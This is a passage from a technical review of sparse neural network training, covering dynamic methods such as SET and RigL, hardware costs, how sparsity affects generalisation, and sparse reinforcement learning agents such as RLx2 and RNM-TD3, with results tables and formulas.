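In the 1,000 × 1,000 layer, this schedule replaces 12,000 connections at first, 6,000 halfway to $T_{\text{end}}$ and none from $T_{\text{end}}$ on. Evci and colleagues set $T_{\text{end}}$ at about three quarters of training for image classifiers, which gives the network time to train with its final connections. Like GMP's pruning window, this schedule doesn't suit an endless stream of tasks. A constant fraction makes more sense there, and Evci and colleagues found that it worked well when it was as small as 0.1.

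### RigL: growing connections by gradient

SET chooses new connections at random. Evci and colleagues developed RigL, short for "rigged lottery", which uses gradients to choose them instead. After dropping the smallest weights, RigL computes the gradient for every absent connection and grows the connections whose gradients are largest in magnitude. These connections should reduce the error fastest at that moment.

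Computing these gradients takes a dense calculation, but only at mask updates. Let $f_D$ be the cost of running one example through the dense network and $f_S$ the cost for the sparse one. Working backwards to get the gradients costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so a SET step costs $3f_S$. With $\Delta T$ steps between updates, RigL's average cost is

$$\frac{3 f_S\,\Delta T + 2 f_S + f_D}{\Delta T + 1}$$

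If $f_S$ is a tenth of $f_D$ and $\Delta T$ is 100, this comes to $0.309 f_D$, compared with $0.3 f_D$ for SET and $3 f_D$ for dense training. On ideal hardware, RigL needs only 3% more computation than SET.

Memory is a bigger obstacle for very large layers. *Sparse Training Theory for Scalable and Efficient Agents* (2021) argues that methods that need information from absent connections don't scale. Evci and colleagues answer that the software can process one layer at a time and store only the largest gradients. *Always-Sparse Training by Growing Connections with Guided Stochastic Exploration* (2024) describes a compromise between SET and RigL that samples some absent connections at random and computes gradients only for those.

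Evci and colleagues compared the methods on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The dense network reached 76.8% accuracy. The GMP figures come from Gale and colleagues:

| Method | Accuracy at 80% sparsity | Accuracy at 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Static sparse training | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Small dense network, similar number of weights | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| SET | 72.9% | 69.6% |
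| RigL | 74.6% | 72.0% |
| GMP | 75.6% | 73.9% |
| RigL, trained five times as long | 76.6% | 75.7% |

Gradients clearly helped here. RigL also kept improving with longer training, while SET levelled off at around 75% accuracy at 80% sparsity. But with normal training time, RigL didn't match GMP. Training RigL five times as long took 1.14 times as much computation as dense training at 80% sparsity, and about half as much at 90%.

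RigL chooses which connections to grow using the gradient from a single batch of examples, which is a less reliable guide when the targets keep moving. Graesser and colleagues found little benefit from growing connections this way in reinforcement learning. Connections to or from a dead neuron also have zero gradient, so RigL, unlike SET, grows them only when it runs out of candidates with larger gradients. In a small digit classifier that Evci and colleagues trained with RigL, 231 of the 400 hidden neurons ended up with no incoming or no outgoing connections. That is useful for compression, but it means that RigL can leave neurons disconnected where SET would keep giving them new connections.

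### Trying many connections over time

Static sparse networks usually do worse than dense ones, and a common explanation is that they have too few weights to find a good solution. Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that moving the connections compensates for this. A network that keeps replacing its connections tries many more of them during training than it holds at any moment. They call this in-time over-parameterisation and measure it by the share of possible connections that have been present at least once:

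$$R_s = \frac{\text{connections present at any time so far}}{\text{all possible connections}}$$

For a static network at 96% sparsity, $R_s$ stays at 4%. The 1,000 × 1,000 layer above also has only 4% of its possible connections at any time, but each cycle it grows 12,000 new ones, chosen at random from the 972,000 that are absent at that point. After 100 cycles, about 72% of all possible connections have been present at some point.

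One hypothesis is that a sparse network can match a dense one if it tries enough connections and gives each enough time to grow. The best evidence comes from longer training runs, in which sparse networks improved as $R_s$ rose and eventually beat dense ones on several smaller image problems. In a control experiment, sparse networks trained for just as long, but their connections stopped moving after the usual training time. Their accuracy was much lower, so longer training alone doesn't explain the gain.

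The hypothesis also helps explain when random growth (SET) works better than gradient-based growth (RigL). On a small network, RigL did better at first, but SET overtook it in longer runs. RigL had a much lower $R_s$ because it kept choosing similar connections. On ResNet-50, RigL remained better, presumably because random search takes too long in such a large network.

$R_s$ alone does not reliably predict accuracy. Networks with very short update intervals reached an $R_s$ of 100% and still did badly, which is why the hypothesis also requires enough time for each connection. Researchers have to judge how much time is enough from the same accuracy curves that the hypothesis is meant to explain. The gains from raising $R_s$ can also be small. In a ResNet-18 classifier at 95% sparsity, raising $R_s$ from about 10% to 24% improved accuracy from 93.34% to 93.94%, and raising it to 35% did not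 improve accuracy further.

RigL matched the dense network on ImageNet at 80% sparsity, reaching 76.91% accuracy with twice the normal training. Liu, Yin and colleagues lengthened the update interval and cut the batch size to 64 so that the network could try more connections. Smaller batches also affect training in other ways, so exploration may not fully explain the result.

All these experiments used fixed data. A dropped connection also loses its learned value, so trying 72% of the connections doesn't make them all available when the task changes.

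### What sparse training saves in practice

The costs above assume hardware that skips every zero. Most software for SET and RigL instead stores full matrices and multiplies them by masks, as GMP does. Sui, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *BARTER*, measured the consequences by training a small image transformer on an iPhone 13 Pro Max. BARTER is their own method, and both it and RigL had about 30% of the prunable weights:

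| Method | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|
| Dense | 1,727 |
| RigL | 1,699 |
| BARTER | 610 |

RigL had removed 70% of the weights and saved less than 2% of the time.

One solution is to store only the connections that exist. Liu, Mocanu and colleagues rewrote SET this way and trained it on a laptop without a graphics processor. For a leukaemia dataset with 54,675 measurements per patient, their network had 1.6 million connections instead of the 2.26 billion in a dense one. An epoch took 61 seconds on a single processor thread. The new version could handle more than a million neurons, up from a maximum of 12,082 in the original SET software. This makes very wide networks possible on cheap machines, but it doesn't show that sparse training is faster than dense training on a graphics processor, which is built for dense matrices.

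Xiao and colleagues saved memory in a similar way. Training with Adam normally stores a gradient and two running averages for each connection, in addition to its weight. They kept these extra values only for connections that were present. At 90% sparsity, this cuts the memory for these values in the sparse layers to about a tenth, plus some space for recording the connections' positions. They note that faster training still depends on better hardware and software support.

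Another option is to arrange the zeros in a pattern that the hardware can use. In an N:M pattern, each group of M neighbouring weights has at most N nonzero weights. Some Nvidia processors have circuits for the 2:4 pattern, which removes half the weights. *RNM-TD3* (2026) applies such patterns to a reinforcement learning agent. At 2:4, the agent's returns are as good as or better than those from dense training. Every few thousand steps, the method updates the mask to keep the largest weights in each group. It still stores the full matrix, so a masked weight keeps its old value and can return.

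The pattern in *RNM-TD3* runs along the rows of each matrix, which speeds up only the forward pass. Speeding up the backward pass would require the pattern along the columns too. The agent makes 7 forward passes and 2.5 backward passes per environment step. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the forward passes account for 58% of the computation, so doubling their speed would make training about 1.4 times as fast. *RNM-TD3* reports no measured speed-up, and its networks, with 256 neurons per hidden layer, may be too small to benefit much.

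BARTER shrinks the matrices themselves by removing whole attention heads and whole neurons in the layers between them, so ordinary dense software runs faster without modification. During training, it moves capacity between layers by deleting a unit that contributes little in one layer and copying a useful unit in another. The original and the copy each get half of the outgoing weights, so the network's output barely changes, and slight differences between the two allow them to diverge.

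On an Nvidia L40 graphics processor, with 90% of the weights in these layers removed, BARTER trained 5.8 times as fast as RigL on one image transformer and 1.7 times as fast on another. Peak memory fell by 81% and 64% respectively, but accuracy was 0.88 and 1.57 percentage points lower than RigL's. BARTER can use the time it saves to train for longer. When Sui and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation in a fine-tuning test, BARTER finished 2.46 points ahead.

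But BARTER gets its speed by giving up sparse connectivity. Its layers are narrower and fully connected, so in effect it trains a small dense network whose shape changes slightly. In the ResNet-50 comparison, SET and RigL both beat a small dense network with a similar number of weights. Any benefit of spreading few connections over many neurons may therefore not carry over to BARTER.

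## What sparsity does to generalisation in supervised learning

A network generalises well if it does well on examples it didn't train on. Many researchers have reported that sparsity helps, but they mean three different things. A sparse network may do better than a dense network with the same number of weights, better than the full dense network, or better on corrupted or unfamiliar data.

### Spreading the same number of weights over more neurons

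Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, ran a clean test of the equal-weights claim. They took ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million weights, and widened its layers. A random mask, fixed before training, kept the number of weights at 11.7 million. For comparison, they also trained a dense network at each width. The accuracies are for ImageNet:

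| Width of first layer | Sparsity of sparse network | Sparse accuracy | Dense accuracy | Dense weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 68.03% | 68.03% | 11.7 million |
| 90 | 49% | 69.56% | 69.11% | 22.8 million |
| 128 | 74% | 70.02% | 70.22% | 45.7 million |
| 181 | 87% | 70.66% | 70.91% | 90.7 million |
| 256 | 94% | 70.53% | 71.89% | 180.6 million |

At width 181, the sparse network gained 2.63 points over the original. The dense network gained 2.88 points with almost eight times as many weights, so most of the improvement came from having more neurons. The sparse network stopped improving at width 256, and its training accuracy began to fall around the same width.

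Other experiments only partly support the equal-weights claim. In Evci and colleagues' ResNet-50 comparison, SET and RigL beat the small dense network, but the static sparse network didn't. *Pre-Defined Sparse Neural Networks with Hardware Acceleration* (2018) reports that wide sparse networks generally beat narrow dense ones, but that the narrow dense ones win when very few connections remain. The claim therefore holds fairly well at moderate sparsity, and better when the connections can change during training.

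### Beating the full dense network

The evidence that sparse networks beat dense ones comes mostly from small, fully connected networks. In *Topological Insights into Sparse Neural Networks*, Liu, Van der Lee and colleagues (2020) trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on CIFAR-10. SET beat the dense network with 5% of its weights, while static random masks needed more than 20% to match it. *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs* (2025) reported that a newer dynamic method beat fully connected image classifiers at up to 99% sparsity.

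Networks of this kind overfit photographs easily, so there is a lot of overfitting for sparsity to reduce. In Mocanu and colleagues' unsupervised experiments, dense models often peaked early and then deteriorated, while sparse ones stayed stable even with a fixed mask. On ImageNet, where overfitting is less of a problem for ResNet-50, the dense network beat every sparse method trained for the normal length of time. *SAFE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) still treats some loss of accuracy as the usual result of sparsity.

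### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

*Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared dense training with RigL and two related methods in nine combinations of network and dataset. The networks were trained on clean images or videos and tested on versions with added noise, blur and other damage. The sparse networks matched or beat the dense ones every time, but most gains were small. RigL raised accuracy from 38.38% to 38.70% for ResNet-50 on corrupted ImageNet and from 51.65% to 52.56% for a smaller network on corrupted CIFAR-100. The largest gain, on video, was 2.7 points.

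Six of these nine networks had lost only 10% of their connections and the other three 40%, so we can learn little from these results about networks at 90% sparsity.

The gains were largest for noise, which mainly damages fine detail. To find out why, Wu and colleagues filtered the test images. Removing fine detail reduced the sparse networks' accuracy less than the dense networks', but both did about equally badly without coarse structure. Sparse networks therefore seem to rely less on fine detail, although this doesn't explain how sparsity causes the difference.

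A network trained on photographs may also be used on other kinds of image, such as sketches. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) uses gradients to find and remove weights that help with only some kinds of image. At 40% sparsity, it came close to the best dense method on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. At 60%, it was competitive on average with ordinary dense training, and accuracy gradually declined at higher sparsities. Because the method chooses which weights to remove with unfamiliar kinds of image in mind, its results don't show that ordinary pruning would help. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (Jin, Carbin and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which pruned networks kept their accuracy on ordinary test data but became worse on noisy or unfamiliar data.

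### Fewer weights to overfit with

The oldest explanation for better generalisation is that a network with fewer weights has less room to memorise its training data. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, give a current mathematical version. For a network with $L$ layers, $N$ training examples and $k$ non-zero weights, they prove that the gap between training and test error is, leaving out logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

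$$\sqrt{\frac{L\,k}{N}}$$

Removing 90% of the weights shrinks this limit by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. But the formula limits only the gap, and even with a small gap, a sparse network can do worse on test data because it fits the training data badly. The real gap may also be far below the limit, in which case lowering the limit needn't change the gap.

Large networks pose a more serious problem for this explanation. Once a network has enough weights to fit all its training data, adding more often improves generalisation. Removing weights should then make generalisation worse, yet pruning sometimes improves it in these networks too.

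### Noise from pruning

Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* that pruning improves generalisation by disturbing the network during training. Adding noise is an established way to reduce overfitting, because the network has to learn features that still work when some of its parts are missing or altered.

They measured the disturbance as the fraction of test accuracy that the network loses immediately after a cut:

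$$\text{instability} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

They then pruned two CIFAR-10 classifiers in several ways, always removing the same total number of filters from each layer. Some versions removed the smallest filters, and others removed random ones or the largest. The versions that disrupted the network more generally ended with higher test accuracy. The correlation between stability and final accuracy was −0.73 for one network and −0.43 for the other. The number of weights can't explain these differences because it was the same in each comparison.

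They also ran a control with matched noise, in which they set the filters to zero for 50 training batches and then let them learn again, rather than deleting them. This network ended with all its weights, but its accuracy was about the same as with permanent pruning, so temporary disruption was enough to produce the benefit.

More disruption helped only up to a point. The benefit was probably larger because most of these experiments left out weight decay and data augmentation, two common ways to reduce overfitting. GMP and SET prune more gently, so they may add much less noise than the harshest versions tested here.

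### Longer training

Many pruning experiments train the sparse network for longer than the dense one. Jin, Carbin and colleagues repeatedly pruned and retrained networks, removing 20% of the remaining weights each round. After ten rounds, a network has about 11% of its original weights, but it has had about ten times as much training as the dense one.

The first control was a dense network trained for as long as the pruned networks, with the same learning rates but without pruning. On clean data, it matched or beat the best pruned network. The classifier VGG-16 did equally well on CIFAR-10 with or without pruning until fewer than 1% of its weights remained. The apparent benefit of sparsity on clean data therefore came from the extra training.

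The result changed when some training images were deliberately given wrong labels. The dense network with extra training did worse than the pruned one in 9 of 13 tests. For VGG-16, the dense network fell short by 3.6 to 34.2 percentage points, depending on how many labels were wrong. The pruned networks did better because they fitted the correctly labelled images much more closely than the wrongly labelled ones.

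The second control trained narrower dense networks for the normal time, which kept the reduction in size but removed the extra training. These networks came within 2.1 points of the pruned networks with wrong labels, but did worse in four of five tests on clean data. Having fewer weights therefore explains most of the benefit with wrong labels, and longer training explains it with clean ones.

Networks trained with GMP or SET usually get as many training steps as the dense networks they are compared with, so extra training can't explain their gains in those cases, but it may explain others. At 80% sparsity, RigL came within 0.2 points of a dense ResNet-50's accuracy after training five times as long. A fair test of generalisation would train the dense network for the same extra time.

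### Very high sparsity and wrong labels

Every method fails when too few weights remain, and a low training error does not guarantee that the network is still learning anything useful. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably*, analysed networks pruned at random before training. Up to a threshold, more pruning improved the guarantee on test error. But they proved that at some much higher sparsity, a network can still fit its training data by memorising noise while doing no better than guessing on new data.

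Moderate sparsity can hurt too. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, trained image classifiers with 20%, 40% or 80% of the labels wrong and pruned them step by step. Test accuracy passed through four stages:

1. At low sparsity, it stayed close to the dense network's accuracy.
2. At intermediate sparsity, it fell, although the network could still fit nearly all the training labels.
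3. At high sparsity, generally above 90%, it rose well above the dense network's accuracy because the network could no longer memorise the wrong labels.
4. At extreme sparsity, it collapsed.

This pattern is called sparse double descent because test error falls twice as sparsity changes. He and colleagues found it even when they removed weights at random. They suggest that accuracy depends on how far the weights move from their starting values. This distance matched the dip in accuracy well on MNIST but less well on CIFAR-100. Flat minima, a common explanation for good generalisation, didn't account for the pattern.

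In another experiment, He and colleagues restored the removed weights to highly sparse networks and continued training at a low learning rate, and the networks overfitted severely. Bartoldson and colleagues found that removing weights temporarily was enough to improve generalisation on clean data, but with wrong labels the weights apparently have to be removed permanently.

The percentage of weights removed is a poor predictor of where the dip occurs. *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise* (2023) found that networks of different original sizes reached their lowest test error with similar numbers of weights left, so a larger network needs a higher sparsity to reach its lowest error.

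The dip also matters less in some settings. He et al. could hardly detect it without wrong labels, and it nearly disappeared when they compared networks by their best accuracy during training instead of their final accuracy. Weight decay removed it in a small digit classifier but not on harder tasks, according to *Can we avoid Double Descent in Deep Neural Networks?* (2023).

### Rare classes

Average accuracy can hide large losses on a few classes. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned networks that diagnose chest X-rays and skin lesions. The X-ray training data had 44,625 images with no finding but only 88 of the rarest condition. With all four pruning methods, accuracy on rarer conditions generally started to fall at lower sparsity and fell further. However, the networks pruned by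 weight size or at random were not retrained afterwards, which exaggerates the damage compared with GMP.

Some of this damage comes from how the pruning is done. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, pruned a small detector of network attacks to 80% sparsity in every layer. Its average score across the 34 types of traffic, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.542 to 0.271. Pruning cut the first layer from 192 weights to 38, which left almost half its filters with no input. When Biswas left the first layer unpruned, the score fell by only 0.013. Ranking all the network's weights in a single list also prevented the collapse, although the same approach badly damaged the language models described earlier.

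Small differences between classes may also be due to chance. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned an image transformer and checked whether each class lost the same amount of accuracy on two halves of the test images. At 90% sparsity the losses were fairly consistent, with a reliability of 0.70. At 70% sparsity reliability was only 0.49, and pruning changed the accuracy of individual classes about as much as fine-tuning without pruning did. The evidence that pruning consistently harms particular classes is much stronger at 90% sparsity than at 70%.

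### Generalising and staying able to learn

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers trained the network on a fixed dataset and tested it on new examples of the same task. That doesn't test plasticity, because a network could generalise well on its first task and still learn the next one slowly, for example if many of its neurons had died.

The two properties can even conflict. Very sparse networks trained with wrong labels generalised better because they failed to memorise those labels. Lyle and colleagues' test of plasticity consisted entirely of memorising random labels, so the same failure would count as a bad result there. If a newly initialised sparse network also failed, the cause would be a lack of capacity rather than a loss of plasticity.

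The explanations don't necessarily carry over either. Extra training improved generalisation on clean, fixed data, whereas extra updates on early experience ruined Nikishin and colleagues' agent. Showing that sparsity preserves plasticity requires experiments in which the data or targets change and the network has to keep learning.

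## How far a reinforcement learning network can be thinned

Researchers first used sparsity in reinforcement learning to shrink agents that had already trained as dense networks. In *Dynamic Sparse Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Mocanu and colleagues (2021) trained agents that were sparse from the first step and changed their connections during training. They combined SET with TD3, an actor-critic agent for simulated robots. TD3 trains two critics and computes its targets from the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate.

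### SET at 50% sparsity

SET normally updates its masks after each pass through the data, but an agent that collects its own data has no such passes. Sokar and colleagues updated the masks every 1,000 training steps and replaced 5% of the connections each time. They also kept the output layer dense.

TD3 computes its targets with delayed copies of its networks, which move a small step towards the current weights at each update. When SET replaces a connection, a copy gains the new one but keeps the old one with a shrinking weight, so it gradually becomes denser. Sokar and colleagues therefore also pruned the smallest weights from each copy after every update to keep its sparsity constant.

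They tested the agent on five robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two and Ant has four. These are the average returns over five runs at about 50% sparsity:

| Task | Dense TD3 | Static sparse TD3 | TD3 with SET |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 11,153 | 10,584 | 11,460 |
| Walker2d | 4,042 | 3,951 | 4,871 |
| Hopper | 2,185 | 3,571 | 3,587 |
| Ant | 4,288 | 4,149 | 5,012 |
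| Humanoid | 3,809 | 4,989 | 5,238 |

SET had the highest average on every task, but moving its connections didn't always account for the gain. The static network achieved 99% of SET's gain over the dense network on Hopper and 83% on Humanoid. Moving the connections mattered more on Walker2d and Ant, where the static network did slightly worse than the dense one. SET's gain on HalfCheetah was smaller than the usual variation between runs.

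With SAC, SET's average was higher than the dense agent's on four tasks and lower on HalfCheetah. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The SAC results therefore show that half the connections can be removed without hurting performance, while the TD3 results include some real improvements.

The sparse TD3 agents also learned faster, reaching the dense agents' final returns in about half the training steps. Sokar and colleagues suspected that dense networks overfit the poor data an agent collects at first, when it acts at random. When they filled the replay buffer at the start with experience from a trained agent, the dense and sparse agents learned at similar speeds early on. This fits the primacy bias that Nikishin and colleagues described, although the test covered only HalfCheetah.

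At 80% sparsity, the HalfCheetah agent learned badly, and Sokar and colleagues called very sparse agents an open problem.

### A broader benchmark

Graesser and colleagues tested higher sparsities on more agents. They trained DQN on 15 Atari games, and SAC and PPO on the same five robots. PPO is an actor-critic agent that learns only from experience collected by its current actor. For each agent, they compared GMP, static sparse training, SET and RigL at sparsities from 50% to 99%. They also trained narrower dense networks with about as many weights as the sparse ones.

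GMP usually performed best. SET and RigL came next, with similar results, and static sparse training was clearly worse. In almost all environments, networks pruned with GMP performed better than the small dense networks.

Matching the full dense network is harder. On average, SET and RigL matched it up to about 90% sparsity with SAC and DQN, beyond which returns fell. They held up especially well on Humanoid and the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. On another Atari game, Qbert, no method matched the full dense network at any sparsity tested, including 50%. SET and RigL still beat the small dense networks on Qbert, so a sparse network can be the best use of a small number of weights and still score lower than the full dense network.

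In the benchmark, sparsity of up to 80% or 90% mostly neither reduced nor improved performance. But when Graesser and colleagues gave DQN a ResNet in place of its usual small convolutional network, GMP at 90% sparsity beat the full dense ResNet, a result that anticipated later work on pruning wide value networks.

The results for PPO were less clear because its returns vary more between runs. Its networks also had only 64 neurons per hidden layer, compared with 256 for SAC, so they probably had fewer unneeded connections. When Graesser and colleagues searched for the best settings for SET with PPO, they found that replacing 0% of the connections at each update worked best. That setting turns SET into static sparse training, so we can learn little about moving connections from the PPO results.

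They ran these searches on only one robot task and one simple control task, and reused the settings elsewhere. A search on Atari would have taken too much compute. The dense DQN network had well-tuned settings from earlier research, so the Atari comparison may understate what sparse networks can do.

### Where the remaining connections should go

Graesser and colleagues found that the Erdős–Rényi rule, which keeps small layers denser, worked significantly better than giving every layer the same sparsity. Take an actor for HalfCheetah that reads 17 numbers, has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and controls 6 joints. At 90% sparsity, the two rules leave these connections:

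| Layer | Possible connections | Kept, uniform | Kept, Erdős–Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (17 × 256) | 4,352 | 435 | 1,950 |
| Hidden (256 × 256) | 65,536 | 6,554 | 3,657 |
| Output (256 × 6) | 1,536 | 154 | 1,536 |

Each joint receives signals from about 26 of the 256 neurons in the last hidden layer under the uniform rule, and from all of them under the Erdős–Rényi rule. The Erdős–Rényi rule also connects each input to 115 neurons instead of 26. It offsets these added connections by removing almost half of the hidden layer's remaining ones. Graesser and colleagues suggest that the rule works because the network can make better use of its observations and of the features it has learned. The rule adds computation in the convolutional networks for Atari, as it did in ResNet-50, but not in these fully connected networks.

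They then varied how SAC divides a fixed number of weights between its actor and its two critics. By default, the actor has 34% and the critics share 66%. Giving the critics only 10% to 20% of the weights greatly reduced returns in both dense and sparse networks. Cutting the actor's share to 10% rarely made a difference, and on Humanoid the small dense networks did best with this split.

One explanation is that the critic's task is harder, since it must evaluate every action while the actor only has to find a good one. Errors in the critic also do more damage, because both networks learn from its estimates. The actor being easier to thin is useful in practice, since a trained robot needs only its actor.

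### Why gradients are a poor guide to new connections

RigL clearly beat SET on ImageNet, but in this benchmark the two were close at most sparsities. RigL sometimes did better when very few connections remained, by a lot on Ms. Pac-Man but only very slightly on Humanoid.

To find out why, Graesser and colleagues measured how consistent the gradients were. For each weight, including the absent ones, they computed the signal-to-noise ratio

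$$\text{SNR} = \frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the weight's gradient over a batch of examples and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The average over all weights could be as low as 0.01 from early in training. It was lower in sparser networks, and lower in actors than in critics.

At a ratio of 0.01, the mean gradient is only $0.01\sigma$. SAC trains on batches of 256 examples, and the random error in a mean over 256 independent examples is $\sigma/\sqrt{256}$, or about $0.06\sigma$, which is six times the mean gradient. If RigL ranks absent connections by gradients this noisy, it chooses almost at random, much like SET, which chooses at random by design.

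This explanation is plausible but unproven. RigL uses only the largest gradients, which may be more reliable than the average, and Graesser and colleagues didn't test whether reducing the noise would put RigL ahead.

### Better targets for a sparse critic

Tan, Hu and colleagues (2022) argue in *RLx2* that very sparse agents fail mainly because their critics estimate values poorly. On a simple pole-balancing task, RigL did better with values from a fully trained dense critic than with values from its own critic. RLx2 keeps RigL's rule for moving connections but changes how the critic learns.

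The first change is to the targets. Instead of one reward, RLx2 adds up $n$ rewards before it relies on the critic's estimate:

$$y_n = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n Q_{\bar\theta}(s_{t+n}, a_{t+n})$$

Here $a_{t+n}$ is the action the actor would choose in situation $s_{t+n}$. An error in the critic's estimate enters the target multiplied by $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $n = 3$, this factor falls only from 0.99 to 0.97, which hardly seems worth the trouble. But errors accumulate, because each target contains an estimate that the critic learned from earlier targets. If the network adds an error $\epsilon$ every time it fits its targets, always in the same direction, the total approaches

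$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma^n}$$

which is $100\epsilon$ for one-step targets and about $34\epsilon$ for three-step ones.

The drawback of longer targets is that the stored rewards came from actions that an older version of the actor chose, and the current actor might act differently. RLx2 therefore uses one-step targets for the first 300,000 steps, while the actor changes quickly. It also checks the replay buffer every 10,000 steps and discards the oldest experience if the actions in it differ too much from what the current actor would choose.

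For each task, Tan and colleagues looked for the highest sparsity at which RLx2 stayed within about 3% of the dense agent. With TD3, this averaged 95% for the actor and 91% for the critics. With SAC, it was 92% and 85%. They then ran the other methods at the same sparsities. The table gives average returns on four robots as a percentage of the dense agent's, and the last column adds RLx2's targets and replay buffer to each method:

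| Network | TD3 | SAC | TD3 with RLx2's targets and buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense | 57.0 | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| Static sparse | 59.3 | 72.4 | 83.6 |
| SET | 65.2 | 93.6 | 90.4 |
| RigL | 71.4 | 93.2 | 99.7 |

The bottom right figure is for RLx2 itself. With SAC, RLx2 reached 105.2%. Both parts of the method improved the results. The new targets and buffer added 24 to 28 points to each sparse TD3 network but only 13 to the small dense one, and moving connections with RigL added another 16 points over a static mask.

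However, the comparison favours RLx2, since Tan and colleagues chose sparsity levels at which RLx2 still worked. They also measured returns against the original dense agents. A dense agent might benefit from longer targets too, so the missing connections could still be lowering returns even when RLx2 matches the original agent.

The gap between RigL and SET is another test of the noisy-gradient explanation. If better targets make gradients more informative, they should help RigL more than SET. The gap widened from 6 points to 9 with TD3, but results on single tasks varied so much between runs that this only weakly supports the explanation.

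Tan and colleagues also took the final mask from an RLx2 run on Ant, kept it fixed, and retrained the network from its original starting weights. The network did almost as well as a dense one when it learned by copying a trained expert, but much worse than RLx2 when it learned by reinforcement. Copying an expert is ordinary supervised learning, so a good fixed mask seems to be enough when the targets don't change, at least on this task.

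### The same methods under equal conditions

*RNM-TD3* compares its own method with SET and RLx2 in otherwise identical TD3 agents, with 11 runs per setting. All of them used one-step targets and an ordinary replay buffer, which removes the parts of RLx2 that improve the critic and leaves something close to plain RigL. RNM-TD3 arranges its zeros in N:M patterns that suit some processors. These are average returns as a fraction of the dense agent's:

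| Task | RNM-TD3, 50% | RNM-TD3, 75% | RNM-TD3, 87.5% | RLx2 masks, 50% | RLx2 masks, 75% | RLx2 masks, 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.14 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Humanoid | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Walker2d | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Without its special targets and buffer, RLx2 averaged only 77% of the dense network's return at 87.5% sparsity. Its near-lossless results at higher sparsities therefore depended heavily on how the critic learned.

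At 75% sparsity, RNM-TD3 still beat the dense agent on two of the four tasks. At 87.5% it did worse on every task, and on Humanoid its performance collapsed. High sparsity alone can't explain the collapse, because SET reached 1.02 on Humanoid at nearly the same sparsity.

The starting weights were part of the problem. A common rule gives a neuron larger starting weights if it has fewer inputs, so that its total input stays about the same size. With one weight left in eight, the rule makes them about 2.8 ($\sqrt{8}$) times as large. Early in training on Humanoid, this could push the actor's outputs to their limits, where gradients almost vanish. The robot then repeated the same actions and fell over. Using the smaller starting weights usual for dense networks raised the average return from 0.28 to 0.90. At 50% and 75% sparsity, the larger weights did slightly better on every task.

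Graesser and colleagues also found that this adjustment helped when all layers had the same sparsity. With the Erdős–Rényi rule, it made no difference to SET and RigL and may have hurt static networks.

The time between mask updates also matters, as it did in image classifiers. On HalfCheetah at 75% sparsity, RNM-TD3's return was 7,895 with an update every 10 steps, 9,036 with one every 4,000 and 8,570 with one every 20,000. Tan and colleagues got their best average with 10,000 steps between updates, and Sokar and colleagues with 1,000. The best interval depends on the method, but very frequent updates did badly in all three.

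### Inputs that carry no information

Some networks may be easy to thin because many of their inputs are useless. In *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) tested an extreme case by adding random numbers to a robot's observations, so that up to 99% of its inputs were noise. They didn't tell the agent which inputs were real. With 90% noise, the HalfCheetah robot has 170 inputs, only 17 of them real.

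Their method, Automatic Noise Filtering (ANF), applies SET only to the input layer, at 80% sparsity. Each input starts with about 51 connections to the 256 neurons of the first hidden layer. A noise input has no consistent relation to reward, so its gradients push its weights up on some examples and down on others. The weights stay near zero, so SET drops those connections. Some of their replacements attach to useful inputs, where they grow and survive, so these inputs gradually gain connections.

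With 90% noise, dense TD3 almost completely failed on Humanoid, with a return of 817, while ANF reached 4,968. The difference was smaller on HalfCheetah, where dense TD3 reached 9,453 and ANF 11,086. A static sparse input layer also beat the dense agent on Humanoid, presumably because less noise got through, but it did much worse than ANF.

These improvements over the full dense network come from filtering noise out of the inputs, so they may not apply to agents with well-chosen inputs. ANF prunes noise easily when the noise averages zero, but less well when it doesn't. On HalfCheetah with 98% noise, shifting the noise to an average of 4 cut the return of ANF with SAC from 9,250 to 637, although the dense agent did worse.

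Grooten and colleagues then made the hidden layer sparse as well. At 95% overall sparsity, the Humanoid agent still reached 4,806, but the HalfCheetah agent fell to 8,358, below the dense agent. The sizes of the layers help explain the difference. In the noisy Humanoid network, the input layer has 93% of all possible connections, and most of those come from noise inputs, so the connections removed are mostly useless. In the HalfCheetah network, the input layer has only 39%, so reaching 95% sparsity means removing many useful connections from the hidden layer.

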